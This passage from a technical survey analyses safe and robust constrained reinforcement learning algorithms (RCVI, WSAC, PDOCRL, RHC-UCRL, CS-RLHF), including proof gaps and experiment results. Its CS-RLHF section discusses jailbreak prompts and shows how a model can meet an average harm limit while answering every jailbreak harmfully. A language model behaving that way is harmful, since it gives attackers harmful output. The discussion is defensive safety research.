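Their algorithm, robust constrained value iteration (RCVI), works in a similar way on tasks with $H$ steps. It needs a simulator that can start from any state:

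1. For each step, state and action, draw $N$ next states from the simulator and use their frequencies as the nominal model. Build the uncertainty set around it.
2. Start at the last step and work backward. For each state, budget and action, compute the worst-case future reward $Q_r$ and the worst-case safety surplus $Q_u$, which is the expected amount by which the run will end above the threshold.
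3. For each state $s$ and budget $c$ at step $h$, choose action probabilities $p(a)$ that maximise $\sum_a p(a)\,Q_r(s,c,a)$ subject to $\sum_a p(a)\,Q_u(s,c,a)\ge-(H-h+1)\varepsilon$. The tolerance on the right allows for sampling error.
4. If no action comes close enough to meeting the requirement, choose the action with the highest reward.

The third step is a linear program with one constraint, so its solution needs to mix at most two actions. The procedure uses separate worst-case models for reward and safety throughout.

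When the uncertainty set limits the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), the stated sample bound is of order

$$\frac{SA\,H^5}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

for $S$ states and $A$ actions, where $\delta$ controls the probability of failure. With 6 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the fraction is 120 million. For KL sets the bound also grows as $1/(\rho\zeta)^2$, where $\rho$ is the set's radius and $\zeta$ the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. If $\rho=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.01$, this factor is a million.

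The number of budget values does not appear in the sample bound, because the budget changes by a known amount at each step and the same simulated next states can be used for every budget. Computation grows with the number of budget values, since the algorithm solves a linear program for each combination of step, state and budget. Ganguly and Ghosh round budgets between $-H$ and $H$ to a grid with spacing $\varepsilon/H$. This takes $2H^2/\varepsilon$ grid points, which is more than the $2H/\varepsilon$ they state but still polynomial. The ten-step example has 2,000 grid points and 120,000 small linear programs.

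### Two gaps in the optimality proof

Two steps fail in Ganguly and Ghosh's argument that, with this many samples, RCVI comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and misses the threshold by at most $\varepsilon$.

The first problem is that RCVI imposes the safety requirement separately in every situation the robot may reach, while the original problem imposes it only on the average over all runs. Suppose a robot goes through the park or along the street, with a known probability of 0.5 each. In the park it earns a safety of 1. On the street it can hurry for a reward of 1 or wait for a safety of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot can always hurry on the street, which gives an average reward of 0.5 and an average safety of 0.5. But RCVI's remaining budget on the street is 0.5, so it makes the robot wait there about half the time, and the average reward drops to about 0.25. The proof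 assumes that the optimal policy meets the requirement in every situation where some policy can, which is false in this example.

RCVI can also return an unsafe policy when a safe one exists. Suppose safety is always 0 in the street, while in the park the robot can choose either a safety of 1 or a safety of 0.5 with a reward of 1. Choosing the safer option gives an average safety of 0.5, which meets the threshold. RCVI selects the other option because a safety of 0.5 covers the remaining budget in the park. The average safety is then only 0.25.

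The second problem is that the remaining budget does not always contain all the information the policy should use. For example, suppose the loading-bay task also has a back street, which gives neither reward nor safety. The nominal probabilities are 0.25 for the main road, 0.5 for the back street and 0.25 for the park, the opponent can shift up to 0.25 of probability between routes, and the safety threshold is 0.25. A robot that waits only after the main road earns a reward of 1 on every route, and its worst-case safety is 0.25. However, the main road and the back street leave the same remaining budget. A policy that depends only on the remaining budget must wait with probability 0.25 after both, since the opponent can reduce the park's probability to zero, and its worst-case reward is 0.81.

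Ganguly and Ghosh's proof replaces any policy with memory by one that takes each action as often as the original does in each state with each remaining budget. Those frequencies depend on the transition model, which the opponent controls. In the example, how often the policy waits in runs with a remaining budget of 0.25 depends on how many of those runs came by road.

These errors do not affect the estimation part of the proof, so the bound is still a guide to how many samples are enough to estimate worst-case values accurately. RCVI's stricter requirement may also appeal to a designer who worries about individual runs, because it does not let a robot offset danger on the street with safety in the park. But meeting that requirement is a different problem from solving the robust constrained MDP, and a good policy for one may not be good for the other.

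### RCVI in experiments

Ganguly and Ghosh compared RCVI with RNPG and a robust version of CRPO on river-swim and on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. On river-swim, RCVI converged in about 50 iterations and stayed within the cost limit, while the other two took nearly 500 iterations to meet the limit. On the random problem, RCVI was at least 15 times as fast, but it occasionally violated the limit during training.

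All three methods ended with about the same reward on river-swim, apart from a slight advantage for RCVI with the smallest uncertainty set. The other two methods ignore the remaining budget, so tracking it seems to have mattered little on this task. The experiments do not test the sample bound. They used 1,000 steps per run and a sample size of 1,000. For runs of that length, the theorem requires around $10^8$ samples per state, action and step even for an error of 100. The budget grid had 10 values on one task and 20 on the other.

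### Why RCVI does not contradict the hardness proofs

RCVI runs in polynomial time for one constraint, whereas the hard rectangular instances have one constraint per clause. RCVI must track a separate budget for each constraint, so its table grows exponentially with the number of constraints. With 2,000 grid points per budget, three constraints give 8 billion budget combinations for every state and step. Ganguly and Ghosh leave a better method for several constraints to future work.

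The hardness proofs also do not cover policies that remember which clause state they visited. RCVI's policies would have this information in the rectangular construction, because each clause has its own cost and the remaining budgets show which clause was visited.

Whether an efficient method exists for problems with a single constraint is still an open question, because RCVI's proof contains errors and does not establish one. RCVI also needs a table of states, and Ganguly and Ghosh leave extending it to large or continuous state spaces as an open problem.

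## Learned policies in place of the oracle

RCVI needs a table of states, and no table can list every camera image or every possible text. For such problems, the policy is a neural network trained in small gradient steps that may never reach the best parameters. Three systems illustrate how much of an oracle guarantee still holds for these learned policies. WSAC learns from recorded data, RHC-UCRL explores while an adversary disturbs it, and CS-RLHF trains language models. All three share a co-author, Arnob Ghosh, and maximise reward minus a rectified penalty with a fixed weight.

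### Learning from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, which suits tasks where exploration would be dangerous. However, the dataset may contain no examples of the actions a new policy would take. If human drivers went straight on at a junction in every recorded run, any estimate of what happens after a turn is a guess. An optimiser that relies on an optimistic guess will select a policy that turns.

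Theorists describe this problem with the ratio $w^\pi(s,a)=d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$, where $d^\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure and $\mu$ is now the distribution of the data. The coverage coefficient is $C^\pi=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^\pi(s,a)^2]}$. If a policy always takes a route that makes up 10% of the records, the ratio is 10 on those records and 0 on the others, so $C^\pi$ is about 3.2. If the route is missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite. Earlier guarantees for constrained problems mostly required a finite coefficient for every policy in the class, so the data had to include every dangerous action.

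Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, require coverage of only one policy, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This may be an existing controller or the behaviour policy, which produced the data. Their algorithm, WSAC, is designed to achieve at least as much reward as the reference policy at no greater cost.

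### Two critics that assume the worst

WSAC trains one critic for reward and one for cost. For a critic $f$, let $f(s,\pi)$ be the average of $f(s,a)$ over the policy's actions. Two quantities guide the training:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big],\qquad \mathcal{E}(\pi,f)=\max_{w}\Big|\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w(s,a)\big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\big]\Big|.$$

The first is the advantage of the policy's actions over the recorded ones, as the critic estimates it. The second measures how badly the critic fits the recorded rewards and transitions under the least favourable weighting $w$ of the records. For the cost critic, the recorded cost $c$ replaces $r$. Each round has three steps:

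1. The reward critic $f_r$ minimises $\mathcal{L}+\beta\mathcal{E}$, so it gives the policy the lowest advantage that still fits the data reasonably well.
2. The cost critic $f_c$ maximises $\lambda\mathcal{L}-\beta\mathcal{E}$, so it gives the policy the highest plausible extra cost.
3. An oracle updates the policy, scoring each action by $f_r(s,a)-\lambda\,[f_c(s,a)-f_c(s,\pi_{\text{ref}})]_+$.

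No record constrains the estimates for the turn at the junction, so the reward critic can assign it a very low value and the cost critic a very high one, and the policy learns to go straight on. A policy that copies the recorded behaviour has $\mathcal{L}=0$ for every critic, so pessimism does not penalise it.

This fallback gives a guarantee when data are unlimited and the critics can represent the true values. Suppose an exact oracle maximises $\mathcal{L}(\pi,f_r)-\lambda[\mathcal{L}(\pi,f_c)]_+$ over a class that contains the behaviour policy. The behaviour policy scores 0, so the policy the oracle returns scores at least 0. Because the critics are pessimistic, the returned policy's true score is at least as high as the score they give it. Its reward per step is therefore at least the behaviour policy's, and its cost per step is higher by at most $1/\lambda$.

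### What the no-regret oracle guarantees

Exact maximisation is intractable for a large policy class, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. They assume a no-regret oracle instead, whose policies do as well on average as any fixed policy. After $K$ rounds WSAC returns a uniform mixture $\bar\pi$ of the policies. With high probability,

$$J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_r(\bar\pi)\le O(\varepsilon_{\text{stat}})+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}},\qquad J_c(\bar\pi)-J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}})\le O(\varepsilon_{\text{stat}})+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\lambda}.$$

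Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are discounted averages per step, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the oracle's average regret. The statistical error $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ records, the best possible rate. Its leading term is $\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\ell/N}$, where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the combined size of the function classes, adjusted for the confidence level. At $\gamma=0.99$, with $C=3.2$, $\ell=20$ and a million records, this term is 1.4, which is larger than any possible reward because rewards never exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 200 million records.

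The weight also has to be large. At $\gamma=0.99$, limiting the last term of the cost bound to 0.01 requires $\lambda=10{,}000$. Mirror descent's standard regret bound grows in proportion to the range of the scores, and so to $\lambda$. Making the weight ten times as large can therefore require 100 times as many rounds to reach the same $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$.

The proof has a gap when the reference policy randomises, because it sets the reference's penalty to zero while WSAC penalises each action separately. For example, a reference policy might choose with equal probability between a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1, and a safe action with reward and cost 0. The risky action's cost exceeds the policy's average by 0.5, so at $\lambda=10$ it scores $1-10\times0.5=-4$, while the safe action scores 0. The oracle converges to the safe action and earns 0, while the reference earns 0.5.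 Penalising the policy's average cost in each state would avoid this, and no-regret methods can handle such a penalty. As written, the reward guarantee covers only deterministic references, although recorded behaviour usually varies.

WSAC also measures safety relative to the reference rather than to a threshold. If the reference in the delivery example is the very cautious policy C, WSAC penalises B for being less safe than C, even though B meets the threshold. The oracle then returns A at weights below $5/6$ and C at higher weights, but never B. Wei and colleagues get a guarantee against the optimal policy by using it as the reference. But the algorithm takes the reference as an input, so a designer would already need to have the optimal policy.

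### WSAC with neural networks

In the practical version, neural networks represent both critics and the policy, and Adam, a standard gradient method, updates them. The critics learn faster than the policy. Gradient steps on the policy's parameters replace the no-regret oracle, and no theorem bounds their regret.

Wei and colleagues tested this version on four simulated control tasks. In one of them, BallCircle, a ball earns reward for circling fast and close to a boundary, and incurs a cost whenever it leaves the safe zone. The cost limit is 1 after scaling. For each task, the table compares WSAC with the other method that earned the most reward while meeting the limit. BC imitates the recorded behaviour, while Safe-BC imitates only the safe runs. BCQL and CPQ adapt Q-learning to recorded data with a cost limit.

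| Task | WSAC reward | WSAC cost | Best other safe method | Its reward | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.75 | 0.27 | BCQL | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| CarCircle | 0.68 | 0.59 | CPQ | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| PointButton | 0.13 | 0.67 | Safe-BC | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| PointPush | 0.07 | 0.52 | BC | 0.13 | 0.67 |

WSAC was the only one of seven methods to meet the limit on all four tasks, which is good evidence that its pessimism about cost works. Where it led in reward, it led by only 0.01 or 0.02, and on PointPush plain imitation got almost twice as much reward. In a separate test on a small tabular problem, WSAC found safe policies even when the behaviour policy was unsafe, which its relative guarantee does not ensure.

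### Multipliers under partial coverage

Wei and colleagues conjectured that methods with a Lagrange multiplier cannot work if the data cover only one policy. Such a method usually has to estimate the cost of every policy it tries before adjusting the multiplier, and the data may not cover all of them. In the same year, three of WSAC's four authors co-authored a multiplier method that needed only partial coverage, though it required an additional function class and knowledge of the data's distribution.

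PDOCRL, the algorithm in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, removed both requirements in 2025. It also learns a weight $w(s,a)$ for each record and estimates the constraint value as the weighted average of the recorded safety scores. This estimate does not require an evaluation of the current policy. The weights have an upper limit, so the algorithm cannot rely heavily on a situation that is rare in the data. Each round makes four updates:

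- A no-regret oracle updates the weights $w$.
- Mirror descent updates the policy.
- A linear optimisation oracle chooses the critic that is least favourable to the current weights and policy.
- The multiplier takes the value that lowers the Lagrangian most.

PDOCRL needs on the order of $C^2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$ records, where $C$ is now the largest ratio of the optimal policy's visit frequency to the frequency in the data. The corresponding bound for *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-8}$, which is a million times as large at $\gamma=0.9$, ignoring other factors. PDOCRL's guarantee is stronger than WSAC's because it is relative to the best feasible policy and doesn't require that policy as an input.

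PDOCRL's guarantee assumes that Slater's condition holds with a known margin and that the critic class contains the true values of every stationary policy. With a smaller class, the max-min problem can have solutions that are not optimal. The paper is theoretical and leaves open how well the method works with neural networks.

The standard formulation still limits an expected cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes methods that also limit how far the policy may depart from the recorded behaviour. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the expected cost to be exactly zero. Because costs are never negative, safe runs cannot then compensate for unsafe ones. However, no policy can have an expected cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails and PDOCRL's guarantee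 would not apply.

### Exploring against an adversary

An agent that collects its own data can test actions that no dataset contains. RHC-UCRL, which Ganguly and colleagues introduced in 2026, does this while a second agent disturbs the environment. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers may respond to an aggressive merge by blocking it. The next state is

$$s_{h+1}=f(s_h,a_h,\bar a_h)+\omega_h,$$

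where $a_h$ is the agent's action, $\bar a_h$ is the adversary's, $\omega_h$ is noise and $f$ is unknown. The adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ takes the place of the worst-case model. The agent wants the highest worst-case reward, provided that its worst-case safety is at least $b$.

The algorithm fits a model that predicts the next state and estimates its own error. Every model within that error is plausible. For example, if the prediction for a car's position is 20 metres with an error of 1 metre, any position from 19 to 21 metres is plausible. The optimistic values $J_r^{(o)}$ and $J_u^{(o)}$ are the highest reward and safety that a pair of policies could achieve under plausible models, and the pessimistic values $J_r^{(p)}$ and $J_u^{(p)}$ are the lowest. Two optimisation steps choose the policies for episode $t$:

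$$\pi_t\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}\Big(J_r^{(o)}(\pi,\bar\pi)-\lambda\big[b-J_u^{(o)}(\pi,\bar\pi)\big]_+\Big),$$

$$\bar\pi_t\in\arg\min_{\bar\pi}\Big(J_r^{(p)}(\pi_t,\bar\pi)-\lambda\big[b-J_u^{(p)}(\pi_t,\bar\pi)\big]_+\Big).$$

The agent and adversary then play these policies in the real environment, and the new data improve the model. Optimism makes the agent try policies that might turn out well, so it may try one that is only possibly safe, and some constraint violations occur during learning. The adversary looks for the disturbance that could do the most damage.

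### Regret and violation bounds

Regret is the total worst-case reward that the agent loses over $T$ episodes, compared with the best feasible policy. Violation is the total amount by which safety falls short of $b$, with no credit for episodes that exceed it. For episodes of $H$ steps, both bounds contain the factor $M_T=(C\beta_T)^H\sqrt{H^3\,T\,\Gamma_T}$:

$$R_T=O\big((L_r+\lambda L_u)\,M_T\big),\qquad V_T=O\big((1+\alpha)\,L_u\,M_T\big).$$

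$\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the environment is to learn, $\beta_T$ scales the model's error estimates, and $L_r$ and $L_u$ limit how fast reward and safety change between neighbouring states. The constant is

$$C=(1+L_f+2L_\sigma)\sqrt{1+L_\pi^2+L_{\bar\pi}^2},$$

where the other $L$'s limit how sharply the environment, the model's error estimate and the two policies respond to small changes. If $L_f=1$ and the others are 0, $C$ is 2. For a task of 500 steps, $C^H$ is then about $10^{150}$. The bounds therefore describe how errors shrink over many episodes of a fixed, short length, and give no useful estimate for long tasks. The same exponential factor appears in the analysis of RH-UCRL, the unconstrained algorithm that RHC-UCRL extends.

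Multiplying out the factor $\alpha$, which is not constant, adds a term of order $TR/\lambda$ to the violation, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. The theorem sets $\lambda=T^\kappa$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and 0.5, so this term grows as $T^{1-\kappa}$. The regret bound contains $\lambda\sqrt T$, which grows as $T^{1/2+\kappa}$. The best compromise is $\kappa=1/4$, where both terms grow as $T^{3/4}$ if $\beta_T$ and $\Gamma_T$ stay roughly constant. Halving the average error per episode then takes 16 times as many episodes.

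The violation measure uses the adversary that the algorithm played, which may not be the worst one for safety. Suppose the adversary in the delivery example chooses between crowded and empty streets, and the agent follows policy A. At $\lambda=0.5$, A scores 8 on crowded streets and $10-0.5\times3=8.5$ on empty ones. The adversary chooses crowded streets, where A scores lower but is safe, so the recorded violation is 0. On empty streets, A would miss the threshold by 3.

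A larger weight reduces this problem. If the adversary optimises exactly, the worst violation exceeds the recorded one by at most $R/\lambda$ plus the error of the learned model. If the gap were larger, the adversary could have lowered the score further by switching to the more dangerous disturbance. The bound on $V_T$ already contains terms of this order, so the worst-case violation per episode also tends to zero whenever the bound does. This argument fails if the adversary optimises only approximately.

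### RHC-UCRL with neural networks

Ganguly and colleagues describe RHC-UCRL as computationally efficient, but also say that its two optimisation steps are hard to solve directly. Their code replaces both steps with actor-critic updates. An ensemble of networks predicts the next state, and their disagreement is used to estimate model error. Other networks represent the agent, the adversary and the choice of plausible model.

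The code trains an optimistic critic and a pessimistic critic. Gradient ascent on the optimistic critic improves the agent and the optimistic model, while gradient descent on it improves an opposing adversary. Gradient descent on the pessimistic critic then trains the adversary that the agent will actually face. The code also replaces the fixed-length task with a discounted one and treats $\lambda$ as a hyperparameter. The regret theorem assumes exact solutions to both steps, so it does not cover the policies this code produces.

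The experiments compare RHC-UCRL with RH-UCRL on two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart while the adversary perturbs their speeds. The cost is the cart's distance from the centre, and its total is limited to 30. With $\lambda=30$, RHC-UCRL came close to a reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed within the limit. RH-UCRL exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000 onwards.

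In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum upright and incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which the pendulum's height is below 0.7. With $\lambda=50$, RHC-UCRL's reward levelled off after about 1,000 episodes and its cost stayed within the limit. RH-UCRL achieved a higher reward but remained unsafe throughout the evaluation.

These results show that the penalty can enforce a constraint on small tasks. The only baseline, RH-UCRL, ignored the constraint, so the results give no reason to prefer a fixed penalty to a multiplier. RH-UCRL also earned slightly less reward than RHC-UCRL on CartPole. Removing a constraint cannot lower the reward an exact optimiser earns, so RH-UCRL's gradient steps probably did not reach the best policy.

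Errors in the adversary's training are more worrying than errors in the agent's, which merely lower its reward, because a weak adversary makes the agent appear safer than it is. Even checking the final policy requires a search over adversaries, and a learned adversary can miss a disturbance that makes the policy unsafe.

### A fixed penalty for language models

CS-RLHF applies the penalty to a language model. The model is the policy, and it produces a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model $r(x,y)$ to predict which responses people prefer. They then adjust the language model to get a high reward while keeping it close to the original model.

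Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues presented in 2024, added a cost model $c(x,y)$ that scores harmfulness. It limits the average cost to a threshold $d$ and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training. Pandit and colleagues object that a multiplier method meets the limit only on average over its iterations. CS-RLHF therefore uses a fixed weight and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\big[\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-d\big]_+.$$

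The theorem states that if $|r|\le R_{\max}$ and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, an exact maximiser earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy and has an average cost of at most $d+\epsilon$. This is the earlier penalty guarantee with a single known model. The proof assumes that the best feasible policy has a non-negative reward. If its reward can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, $\lambda$ must be at least $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$.

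The gradient rule is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\big\{\mathbb{E}[c]>d\big\}\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[c],$$

so training pushes against harmful responses only while the average cost exceeds $d$. The code estimates this average from the current batch and updates the model with PPO. Suppose a batch contains four responses with costs 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The average is 0.3, so the harmful response receives no penalty. If the reward model rates it as helpful, the update may even make such responses more likely.

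The main experiments used $\lambda=20$, which Pandit and colleagues chose by trial. Their settings clip scores at 50. If this is also the bound on reward, the theorem limits the excess cost to 2.5, although costs lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee an excess of at most 0.05, $\lambda$ would have to be 1,000. Even $\lambda=30$ suppressed many helpful responses, while weights between 3 and 10 left many answers to jailbreak prompts unsafe. (Jailbreak prompts are requests worded to get around a model's safety training.)

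The listed thresholds, −0.4 and −0.5, are also doubtful, because no policy can meet them if costs are never negative. The penalty would then always apply, and the objective would reduce to reward minus 20 times cost. The list may contain an error, since the paper elsewhere treats scores below 0.5 as safe. Negative thresholds make sense for Safe RLHF's cost model, whose safe scores are negative.

### The cost model and the penalty

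CS-RLHF also replaces the cost model. Safe RLHF trains its cost model on both safety labels and comparisons between responses. A prompt with $k$ responses gives up to $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, so the comparisons can dominate training and push a safe response's cost above the threshold merely because other responses are safer. Pandit and colleagues use only labels, fine-tuning the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 responses marked safe or unsafe.

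To compare the designs, they also trained the new model on Safe RLHF's data and tested both models on 1,000 examples from it. Safe RLHF's model identified all 534 unsafe responses but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. The new model was far more accurate overall. It marked only 22 safe responses as unsafe, though it missed 8 unsafe ones, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake.

Further experiments separate the effect of the cost model from that of the training objective. The table gives results on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts, with one response per prompt. WildGuard is an independent safety classifier.

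| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, human verdict | Safe and helpful, human verdict | Safe, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and by 20.5 with the new one. The second increase is too large to be sampling noise across 200 prompts, and WildGuard's verdicts agree. On the group's own prompts, the safe share also rose, from 64.0% to 70.3% with the old model and from 75.3% to 93.6% with the new one. One likely explanation is that the old model marks most responses as unsafe, so a penalty based on its scores does little to distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones.

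Given the doubt about the threshold, the penalty may always have been active. If so, the experiment compared a constant weight on cost with an adjustable one, and the rectification made no difference. The table is good evidence that the whole CS-RLHF recipe is safer than Safe RLHF, but weaker evidence that the rectified penalty is the reason.

Human evaluators also compared complete systems on 1,172 prompts, with ties counting as half a win. CS-RLHF's win rate against Safe RLHF was 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. Against two versions of SACPO, a newer method, its win rates were 60% and 57% for helpfulness, but 52% and 51% for harmlessness, too close to 50% to establish an advantage.

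### What "certifiable" covers

The theorem behind CS-RLHF's name concerns an exact maximiser and the average cost that a learned model assigns over the training prompts. PPO does not guarantee an exact maximiser. The theorem also leaves out terms in the actual training objective that keep the language model close to its starting point and its earlier training data.

A model can also meet a limit on average cost while failing on the prompts that matter most. Suppose 5% of prompts are jailbreaks and the limit is 0.1. A model that answers every jailbreak harmfully, at a cost of 1, and every other prompt harmlessly, at a cost of 0, has an average cost of 0.05 and meets the limit. An attacker who sends only jailbreaks would then get a harmful answer every time. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety only in expectation. Protecting against attackers would require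 constraining the worst-case cost over prompts, an approach comparable to RHC-UCRL's use of an adversary.

The guarantee also does not cover the cost model's mistakes. On 1,000 random prompts, the model classed 898 of CS-RLHF's responses as safe, but human experts judged 56 of these (about 6%) to be unsafe. On JailbreakBench, 17 of CS-RLHF's 200 responses were unsafe, compared with 86 for Safe RLHF. This is a large improvement, but it does not ensure that every response is safe.

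Developers can certify the average cost without trusting the optimiser. If costs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average over 1,000 fresh prompts within 0.043 of the true average with 95% confidence. The bound holds for any trained model, whether its developers used a penalty or a multiplier, but it covers only prompts from the same distribution and harm that the cost model detects.

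CS-RLHF comes closest to a guarantee for individual responses at deployment. The system generates $N$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda[c-d]_+$. With ten candidates, it can score every one, so this step is an exact oracle over those ten. If at least one candidate is safe and has a non-negative reward, setting $\lambda=R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the cost of the returned response below $d+\epsilon$.

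On 80 prompts with ten candidates each, a human expert judged 76 of CS-RLHF's chosen responses safe, against 49 for Safe RLHF. Exact selection still left four unsafe responses, which can happen when the scores are wrong or all ten candidates are unsafe. Generating more candidates makes a safe one more likely, but it also makes it more likely that one is a harmful response that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Pandit and colleagues therefore also propose choosing among the candidates at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores.
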